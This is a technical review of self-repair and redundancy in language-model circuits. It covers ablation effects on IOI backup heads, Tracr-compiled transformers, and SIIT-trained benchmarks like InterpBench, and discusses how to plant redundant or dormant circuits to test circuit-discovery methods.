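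Across many layers, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treated this figure as a rough indication because the ratios were unstable and they had capped them between 0 and 100%. Rescaling doesn't explain the IOI backups, which kept about 80% of their growth in importance when *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalisation factors.

Much of the self-repair in later components came from a few MLP neurons that cancel part of a head's effect, and cancel less when the head is removed. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most active of 11,008 neurons in the final MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among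 the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest.

Rushing and Nanda also tentatively explained why later heads take over when an earlier one is ablated. Several heads may be able to do the same task, such as moving a name, and the first to do it removes the signal that the task still needs doing. If that head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. Consistent with this explanation, when they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the primary name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have replacements.

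They thought circuit discovery could tolerate most of this repair on general text, because repair there is usually partial and a few components matter so much more than the rest that their effects still stand out when reduced. But they warned that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, which circuit researchers normally use.

### Does the ablation create the repair?

Ablation can also put a model into internal states that no input would produce, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extend this into a general argument that the components that seem to compensate are responding as they always do, and that the ablation has only changed their input.

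They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they called the core, carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, m their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose

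λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of the two, so it no longer indicates which of the two statements the model is reading.

Standard ablations set the dose λ to a value that the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose a core neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 3. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, which injects three times the signal for "false" rather than just removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, the same ablation gives λ = +3, which triples the existing signal.

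Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. But when a pair has similar activations, Δ is small and the dose can be large, up to 5.1 in these experiments. Resample ablation from a balanced set gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond. They defined a component's contribution, E, as the amount by which the margin for the correct verdict falls when the component takes its value from the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and 1, they fitted

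E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is roughly E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. In the intact model (λ = 1), the neuron contributes −1.06, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at −1. Someone who compared only the doses of 1 and −1 would see the neuron go from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, which looks like a backup switching on. The intermediate doses show that the change is gradual.

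Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked.

They repeated the test on the IOI circuit, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, and seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of the seven were backup name movers, whose slopes sum to −0.31. The negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.89. By this measure, weaker opposition from head 10.7 contributes more to the model's resilience than the five backups combined.

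The case for one general mechanism is weaker than the case against uncalibrated ablation. Ahmad and colleagues tested their linear fits at doses of ½ and −½, which lie between the doses used for fitting, and a quadratic curve through the same points predicted the results better. They accept that the test shows the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is linear.

A straight line would not rule out a dormant backup either. In the two-component model of a dormant backup, lowering A steadily from 1 to 0 on the clean prompt raises the backup D steadily from 0 to 1, so D follows a straight line with a negative slope even though it does nothing in the intact model. A standing counterweight differs from a dormant backup in what it contributes before the ablation. On IOI, the backups' combined direct contribution before the ablation is positive, so their response is hard to describe simply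 as the release of opposition.

The paper refutes the inference that compensation must come from a special repair process, and it gives a good reason not to compare amounts of self-repair between studies that used different ablations. But GPT-2 small still completes IOI sentences without its three name movers, and a complete circuit has to include whatever makes that possible. Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out components that have almost no link to the core in the intact model and activate only under ablation. Their main evidence comes from one task and from components selected because their outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood. Their IOI test is small, and which heads pass depends partly on whether the intact model is included among the fitted doses.

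### Opposition in intact models

Opposing components can be seen without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream of intact models, over about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

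The models learn this correction during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating the earlier layer should therefore also weaken the correction, so the measured effect would understate the layer's own output.

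GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without systematic opposition between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 small has only individual opposing heads, such as head 10.7. A test that planted only the kinds of redundancy seen in GPT-2 small would therefore leave out the opposition between layers that is common in newer models.

### A search that found no backup

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that found compensation, but Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup circuit and didn't find one. The task was to predict whether a person or an inanimate cause comes next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm".

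Punzo and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and for each model kept the smallest circuit they tested that reached 85% faithfulness. This circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the others. Cutting the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four. They then deleted the whole circuit and searched what was left. The best circuit they could find had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and less in the other models. When they deleted only the top 20 connections and searched again, the scores were also close to zero, including 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.03 in Llama.

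This is good evidence that no second compact circuit exists for EAP-IG to find on the same task. Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or might appear only with different data or a different measure of success.

The result also depends on which connections are deleted. The link from the input to the first MLP was among the highest-ranked connections, and a backup later in the model might depend on the same link. In IOI, Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they removed the last stage of the circuit and left the earlier stages running. If they had also removed the heads that detect the repeated name, the backups would probably have lacked the input they need. The animacy result therefore does not settle whether these models have spare components that share an early stage with the main circuit.

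### What to plant

The natural cases suggest four forms of redundancy for planted tests:

- Duplicates do the same job at the same time, as the three name movers do. In trained models the overlap is likely to be partial and to depend on the prompts, so exact copies are only the simplest case.
- Dormant backups take over when another component fails. The IOI backups are the nearest natural example, but they are partly active beforehand, so a test should vary how quiet the backup is in the intact model.
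- Opposing components weaken a signal and relax when it disappears. Head 10.7 and the erasing MLPs do this without being able to replace what was lost.
- Rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger after an ablation. It belongs to no particular component, and a test model without normalisation cannot reproduce it.

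## What do compiled transformers test?

Writing a model's weights by hand is practical only for something as small as a two-head gate, so researchers use a compiler such as Tracr for anything larger.

### From program to weights

Tracr compiles programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed so that each operation matches something a transformer layer can do. A program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (`indices`), and builds new sequences from them in two ways:

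- An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without looking at the others, as an MLP does. For example, `tokens == "x"` turns "x a c x" into 1, 0, 0, 1.
- A select–aggregate pair moves information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a sequence's values over the marked positions.

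RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to estimate how many layers and heads a task needs, but they didn't generate weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that generates transformer weights from RASP programs.

Their main example computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". In essence, the program is:

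```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
share   = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions selected | `share` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0–1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0–2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0–3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps:

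1. It represents the program as a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to `share`.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation separately. The first line becomes an MLP, and the other two lines together become an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers. The head needs the MLP's result, so it goes into the second layer.
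5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled model has two layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. Of the 14 dimensions in the residual stream, 12 hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant) and the other two hold `is_x` and `share`. The positions determine where the head attends, and the head copies `is_x` from there. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. The selected positions therefore get almost exactly equal weights and the others get almost none, which produces the average that `aggregate` is defined to return.

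### The recovery tests

Conmy and colleagues tested circuit discovery on two compiled models. One was the proportion model, for which their answer key has 10 edges. The other was a three-layer model that reverses a list, with a key of 15 edges. When ACDC replaced what the cut edges carried with zeros, Conmy and colleagues found that it recovered both circuits exactly, at any threshold above 0. With activations from corrupted inputs, it did much worse. These are the ROC-AUC scores for edges:

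| Method | Proportion, zeros | Reversal, zeros | Proportion, corrupted | Reversal, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

Conmy and colleagues drew each curve in the least favourable way between the circuits that a method returned, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the method ranked the wrong edges first. They also reported that corrupted inputs needed randomised positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Without this randomisation, ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position.

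Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning also passed the test with zeros, recovering both circuits perfectly. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) extended the evidence to four other compiled programs, which copy, echo, reverse or swap parts of a string. It used a different form of learned mask and recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits.

Researchers can also use compiled circuits to calibrate their tests of circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three strict tests. In the first, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. In the second, the model's score after the circuit is removed should be unrelated to its original score. In the third, every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge added at random. The two compiled circuits, proportion and reversal, passed all three tests, while the IOI and greater-than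 circuits passed none. Like the completeness test, the second test could expose a duplicate that the circuit leaves out, but neither compiled model contains a duplicate.

### Two answer keys for one program

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the poor scores with corrupted activations to the answer key. In the proportion model, only the input, the first MLP, the head and the output matter. Three of the edges between them are uncontroversial: the input feeds the MLP, the MLP feeds the head, and the head feeds the output. A fourth edge goes directly from the input to the head, which uses it only to read positions.

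Zero-ablating the fourth edge removes the position information. All the attention scores become equal, so the head averages `is_x` over the whole sequence, including a marker that Tracr puts at the start. For "x a c x", the model would output 2/5 at every position instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the edge belongs to the circuit.

Resample ablation might instead replace the edge's value with its value from the input "c x a a". The edge carries the same positional information for the third token in both inputs, so the output doesn't change. By this test, the edge doesn't belong to the circuit.

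Conmy and colleagues had used the key for zero ablation throughout. Miller and colleagues made a second key containing only the edges that matter under resampling, and reran ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. All three methods now recovered both circuits perfectly.

Miller and colleagues had also changed the last two methods to score edges. The earlier versions scored components and then included every edge between two important components, even if that edge carried nothing useful. This change cannot explain ACDC's improvement, because ACDC already worked on edges. The second key follows from the RASP program and the type of ablation, so Miller and colleagues did not simply fit it to the results.

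How the proportion model works is undisputed, but the two keys differ on whether working out a token's position is part of the task. It is part of the task under zero ablation, but position is taken as given under resampling. Randomising the positional embeddings, as Conmy and colleagues did, makes position part of the task again because it then differs between the clean and corrupted runs.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. A compiled model implements a known program, but the researcher still has to choose an intervention before deriving an answer key from that program. If the key assumes one intervention and the method uses another, the method can score badly even when its result is correct for the intervention it used.

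### Why the test is easy

Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks often seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by having features share directions, which researchers call superposition, so ablating a component can disturb several features at once. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, so the rescaling that causes some self-repair cannot occur. RASP programs give definite answers instead of probabilities, so Tracr models have no components like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which only make an answer a little less likely.

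Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The proportion model still worked after compression from 14 dimensions to 6. A model that sorts numbers kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The compressed model apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program no longer described the model exactly, so it couldn't be used as an answer key for the compressed version.

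Training from scratch doesn't reliably produce the programmer's solution either. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each model the number of layers and heads that the task's RASP program required. The best models exceeded 99% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on the eighth. But the attention patterns clearly matched the program's on only one task and partly matched on another. For sorting, a model with one layer fewer than the program requires did just as well, apparently by counting how often each token occurred.

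The most serious limitation of compiled models for studying redundancy is that they have none unless the programmer writes it in. ACDC's perfect score therefore gave no evidence of how it handles OR gates, where it finds only one of the two inputs. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, a trained model, from 12 random starting points for each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful, but the overlap between any two was usually only 0.5 to 0.7 (edges in both divided by edges in either). Bhaskar and colleagues suggested that some components might be redundant.

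Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on the simpler Tracr models, so failure on a Tracr model counts against it. They accept that a method that can interpret Tracr models may still fail on trained ones. They therefore recommend compiled models for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues likewise call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar".

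This defence is mostly right, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might fail because it relies on some property of trained models that compiled ones lack. Gradient methods are a plausible example. When a Tracr MLP takes a number as input, it sorts the number into buckets and looks up an output for each bucket. Its output is therefore flat around the expected values, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. The experiment by Miller and colleagues adds a second possible explanation for a failure, since a mismatched key had made all three methods seem to fail. A failure on a compiled model is strong evidence against a method only once the researcher has ruled out both explanations.

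Larger collections make the test broader, though not more realistic. TracrBench contains 121 programs with their compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write the programs, but in 2024 GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 right with five attempts at each, so people wrote the rest. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the largest compiled models have 2.7 million parameters. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a much larger, automatically generated set, used to train a model that translates weights back into RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that random combinations of operations are often hard to decipher and don't resemble realistic algorithms.

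A newer compiler, *ALTA* (2024), comes with an interpreter that runs a program symbolically, so a researcher can compare each result with the compiled transformer's. ALTA covers many kinds of deterministic algorithm, but its support for arithmetic is limited. Like Tracr, it doesn't support probabilistic outputs.

Compiled programs are harder to turn into trained models than to collect. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) took 30 candidate programs from TracrBench and used the training procedure of InterpBench, a set of models trained to contain known circuits. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left 8 usable models.

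### Writing redundancy into a program

No published study appears to have compiled a program with deliberately duplicated branches and run circuit discovery on it. The closest test is the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues wired by hand. A compiled version would need only a few lines. The following sketch reports, at every position, whether the sequence begins with "x":

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
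a      = aggregate(select(indices, 0, ==), is_x)
b      = aggregate(select(indices, 1, <), is_x)
answer = a or b
```

Both selectors pick out position 0, one as the position equal to 0 and the other as the position below 1. They are defined differently to keep the two routes as separate components. Weiss and colleagues note that a compiler can merge aggregations into one head if they share a selector and a layer.

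The programmer also has to put the OR after the heads, because Tracr doesn't allow `or` between selectors. If one head added two selectors' scores, a position that both selected would score 2, and a position that only one selected would score 1. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so the head would attend to positions that both selected and ignore positions that only one selected.

The compiled model would have an MLP that computes `is_x`, two heads that copy its value from position 0, and a second MLP that computes the OR. Both heads output "true" on a clean prompt, which begins with "x", and "false" on a corrupted prompt, which begins with another letter. If ablation uses corrupted activations, the complete circuit has six edges: one from the input to the first MLP, two from the first MLP to the heads, two from the heads to the second MLP, and one from the second MLP to the output. Zero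 ablation would add edges that carry only positions or constants, for the reason Miller and colleagues gave.

With corrupted activations, ACDC would keep only one head, as it did with the hand-wired gate, and cut both edges of the other. The resulting circuit would be faithful but contain only four of the six edges, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

The results of other combinations of method and ablation depend on how the model stores "true" and "false". If a programmer stores them as the numbers 1 and 0 and replaces the last line with `a + b > 0`, zero ablation of a head has the same effect as giving it the corrupted value, and the gate behaves much like the hand-wired one.

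The programmer can also store the values as categories, with one dimension for "true" and another for "false". Tracr then computes the OR by looking up the pair of values in a table. A simple way to build the table is to have one unit for each pair, such as

ReLU(a_false + b_true − 1),

which is 1 only if both values are present. If head a takes its corrupted value, this unit switches on and the answer is still "true". But if a researcher sets head a's output to zero, it is neither "true" nor "false". No unit switches on, and the model gives no answer. Removing either head now breaks the model, so the OR gate behaves like an AND gate.

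The table also causes an error in EAP's estimate. In the clean run, the active unit is the one for "true, true". The gradient reflects that this unit would switch off if head a changed to "false", but not that the unit for "false, true" would switch on in its place. If performance is the "true" output minus the "false" output, EAP gives each head a score of magnitude 1, although corrupting either one alone changes nothing. EAP would find both routes because of this error.

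The expected results for the two heads, when each method is run by noising, are:

| How the model stores true and false | Replacement | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | zero or corrupted | one head | neither | one head |
| Categories | corrupted | one head | both | one head |
| Categories | zero | both | both | both |

In the last row, all three methods would find both heads, but only because zero ablation had removed the redundancy. ACDC and Edge Pruning both used zero ablation when they achieved their perfect scores on compiled models, so anyone who adds a duplicate branch to those tests should first check that the model still gives the right answer when either branch is ablated alone.

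Denoising by direct patching should find both heads however the model stores the values, as it does with the hand-wired gate.

A dormant backup would be harder to compile. The natural way to write one is `a or (b and not a)`, where the second part stays off while `a` is true. But this is logically the same as `a or b`, and Tracr combines consecutive elementwise operations, so the backup could disappear during compilation. To keep it as a separate component, the programmer could pass `b and not a` through another attention head before the final OR.

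## Can a network be trained to contain one known circuit?

Compiled models have a known mechanism but unrealistic weights. Ordinary training produces realistic weights, but the network may solve the task in a way that nobody intended. Interchange intervention training (IIT) also sets the weights by gradient descent, but its loss depends partly on whether chosen components carry out chosen steps of a program. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced IIT to help networks generalise to new cases, and other researchers later used it to build test models.

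### Making a network match a program

An interchange intervention is the same operation as resample ablation. The base b is the input that the model runs on, and the source s is the input that supplies the replacement value. The same swap is possible in a program, because one can overwrite a program's variables too. In IIT, the experimenter maps each variable V of the program to one or more components, makes the same swap in the program and the network, and trains the network to give the program's output. The interchange loss is

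Σ Loss( P(b; V ← s), N(b; π(V) ← s) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s.

Here P is the program, N is the network and π(V) stands for the components mapped to V. The notation V ← s means that V is set to the value it has on input s.

If this loss is zero, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the program. In practice, researchers track interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

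Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four inputs. The target program has the variables V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂, mapped to h₁ and h₂.

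With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, swapping V₂ makes both variables 1 in the program, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ is then 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, so the output is "false". The network had relied on a small leak of each input into the other unit, and the swap removes it. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update on one failed swap raised the accuracy to 100%. The update left the two leaking weights at 0.05 and made the main weights large enough that the leak didn't matter. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy even when its loss is above zero and a component contains small traces of the wrong variable.

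### Work outside the map

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, pointed out that IIT never swaps the components that have no variable mapped to them. Their example is a network with three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, with only one node mapped. The work could be spread over the nodes like this, where A is the mapped node:

A = x

B = 2A

C = 2

output = A + B + C

Swapping A gives s + 2s + 2 = 3s + 2, which matches the program's output, so the interchange loss is zero. Yet B supplies two thirds of the dependence on x. If the answer key lists only A, a circuit-discovery method that correctly reports B gets a lower score.

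Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to prevent this, adds a strictness loss:

Σ Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← s) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s.

U is an unmapped component and y_b is the correct output for the base input. Swapping an unmapped component should not change the output. In the example, swapping B gives b + 2s + 2 instead of 3b + 2, so the strictness loss penalises B. It doesn't penalise C, because C has the same value on every input. A third term, the behaviour loss, trains the network to give the right answer when nothing is swapped.

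Because of the constant part, setting C to zero would change the output even though swapping it does not. The trained models show the same pattern. In one that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zero-ablating an unmapped component changed up to 100% of the outputs, while swapping one changed almost none. An answer key from SIIT is therefore valid for resample ablation but can be wrong for zero ablation, as Miller and colleagues found for the compiled models.

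### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The other implements a simplified IOI circuit that leaves out the backup heads. In this circuit, one head finds the repeated name, another passes it on, and a name mover raises the scores of all the other names.

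Each Tracr program's compiled model served as the target for a new transformer. This transformer had up to four attention heads per layer, whereas compiled models usually have one or two, so that some heads had no part in the circuit. Each compiled head was matched with a random head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP with the MLP in that layer.

The published evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based models. Gupta and colleagues trained each one until it reached 100% on held-out inputs for both interchange intervention accuracy and the share of unmapped-component swaps that left the output unchanged. They then measured how often swapping a single component changed the output. In 11 of the 16 models, swapping any mapped component changed it practically every time. No unmapped component changed it more than 9% of the time, and most never did. Models trained with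 IIT alone failed this check because several of their unmapped components had large effects.

The weights of SIIT models also look like those of normally trained networks. On the program that computes the share of "x" tokens, the KL divergence between the weights of one MLP matrix and those of a normally trained model was 0.16 for SIIT and 6.87 for Tracr. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC at many thresholds, mean-ablated what it rejected, and compared how accuracy fell. The accuracy curves of normally trained models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of SIIT models and 0.57 with those of Tracr models. ACDC also tended to find the circuits more easily in the Tracr versions.

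These checks test whether the weights are realistic, but the circuits are much simpler than natural ones. Each model performs one task, and the Tracr-based models, like the compiled ones, have no layer normalisation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84 of the circuits have 1.94 components on average, with a range from 1 to 10. A circuit with one component cannot contain a duplicate. The paper also tested whether AI agents could explain what each component does. The best agents chose the right type of role for 79% of components and described 83% of the tasks correctly.

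### How the search methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 models and scored each by the ROC-AUC for edges. Subnetwork probing appears twice, once with masks on whole components (node-wise) and once with masks on edges. ACDC scored best. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

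| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing, edge-wise | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Subnetwork probing, node-wise | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

The clearest benefit of having more test cases is that they distinguish node-wise probing from ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004), which earlier comparisons on a few circuits had not done. ACDC's lead over edge-wise probing is statistically significant but very small, and its lead over EAP-IG could be due to chance.

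EAP's last place is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% on both measures. EAP relies only on the gradient at the clean input, so the training procedure may have put it at a disadvantage it would not have on an ordinary model.

A method that makes no interventions can also do well on these models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes CircuitLasso, which records activations during normal runs and uses sparse linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. On the same 16 cases, it matched the accuracy of EAP and EAP-IG with a fraction of the computation. But CircuitLasso can't detect a backup that stays inactive in normal runs, because it only uses data from those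 runs. A benchmark on which it performs as well as the other methods is therefore unlikely to test for dormant backups.

### What redundancy survives the training

The two losses rule out most redundancy that involves a mapped component. For example, a network might have a mapped component A and an unmapped dormant backup D = ReLU(x − A). Suppose x is 1 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Replacing A's value with its value on the source input sets A to 0, and the program's output becomes 0. In the network, D rises to 1 and restores the original output, so the interchange loss penalises the mismatch. It also penalises a permanent duplicate, where an unmapped component copies x and an OR gate joins it to A, because the network's output stays at 1 when it should fall to 0.

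The strictness loss removes any unmapped component that changes the output when swapped alone. Unmapped components that compensate for each other can survive, depending on how training chooses which components to swap. The algorithm Gupta and colleagues published for the 16 main models chooses one unmapped component at a time.

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this was a loophole. They imagined two unmapped heads that both do the circuit's job, with a later MLP that compares the heads' outputs and discards the one that disagrees. A small model shows when this can work. Let A = x be the mapped component, let B and C be unmapped copies of A, and let the output be the majority value of the three. With x = 1 on the base input and x = 0 on the source:

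| Swapped | A | B | C | Output | Output that the losses require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The published algorithm makes only the single swaps, and this network gets a perfect score on those because B and C read from A and change along with it. If B and C read x directly, they would outvote A when A was swapped, and the interchange loss would penalise them.

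The answer key for this network would contain A and its link to the output. But cutting that link alone changes nothing, since B and C still form a majority. ACDC would keep two of the three links into the output, so at least one of them would count as an error. Depending on the order of its search, it might also drop A's link, the only one of the three in the key.

It is not known whether any of the 16 models works like this, but one result is consistent with it. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated unmapped components one at a time, almost nothing changed. When they ablated all of them together, the accuracy of the 14 classification models ranged from 63% to 100%, and the accuracy of the model that computes shares of "x" fell to 0%. Mutual backup would produce this pattern, but so would many small shifts that add up, or internal states so unusual that the model breaks down. Gupta and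 colleagues favour the last explanation. In the "x" model, an answer counted as wrong if it moved by 0.05, and 84% of the answers moved by less than 0.25, though 0.25 is still a large error for a share between 0 and 1. A better test would replace all the unmapped components' values with their values from one other input, because each component would then have a value that it really produces.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso closed the loophole by including each unmapped component in the swap with a probability of 50%. Gupta and colleagues did the same for the 69 models they added later, to prevent backup behaviour. Any given pair is swapped together a quarter of the time, which is enough to penalise the majority network. Larger groups are swapped together less often. If any one of ten components could support the answer alone, only swapping all ten would show it, which happens about once in a thousand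 draws.

Joint sampling still doesn't prevent redundancy inside a mapped component. SIIT treats each head and each MLP as a unit, so two neurons in the same MLP can duplicate each other. In the IOI model, each step of the circuit is mapped to an entire layer, where several heads could split a task or duplicate it. Otherwise, a well-trained SIIT model contains only the redundancy in its target program. A good score on InterpBench is evidence that a method can find non-redundant circuits in realistic weights, but it is little evidence of how the method handles OR gates or backups.

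### Planting redundancy on purpose

The same training can plant redundancy if the target program is redundant. The simplest such program is

V₁ = x

V₂ = x

output = V₁ OR V₂

with V₁ mapped to head A and V₂ to head B. These swaps determine what the network has to do:

| x on base | x on source | Swapped | Program's output | What the network has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | V₁ | 1 | losing A does no harm |
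| 1 | 0 | V₂ | 1 | losing B does no harm |
| 0 | 1 | V₁ | 1 | A alone can switch the output on |
| 0 | 1 | V₂ | 1 | B alone can switch the output on |
| 1 | 0 | V₁ and V₂ | 0 | nothing else supports the output |

The third and fourth rows prevent the network from relying on only one head. The published algorithm covers the first four rows, since it swaps one variable at a time. It would miss a hidden third component that switches on only when both heads fail, because that component stays off in normal runs and when only one variable is swapped. Ruling out such a component requires the joint swap in the last row.

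A dormant backup needs the joint swap even more. Its target program could be

V₁ = x

V₂ = x AND NOT V₁

output = V₁ OR V₂

with V₂ mapped to a component in a later layer than V₁. In a normal run V₂ is always false. If V₁ is swapped from true to false, V₂ becomes true and the output stays true, so the network has to contain something that takes over. But single swaps don't determine which component does so. Swapping the intended backup alone replaces "false" with "false", and so does swapping an unmapped component that does the job in its place. Only when V₁ and V₂ are both set to false does the program's output become false, and a network with its backup in the wrong place then gives the wrong answer.

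So training would have to sample groups of mapped variables, much as the newer version already samples groups of unmapped ones. Tracr might merge the backup with other operations, but an experimenter can avoid this by writing the target by hand, as Gupta and colleagues did for IOI. A numerical version of the target could also set how active the backup is in the intact model.

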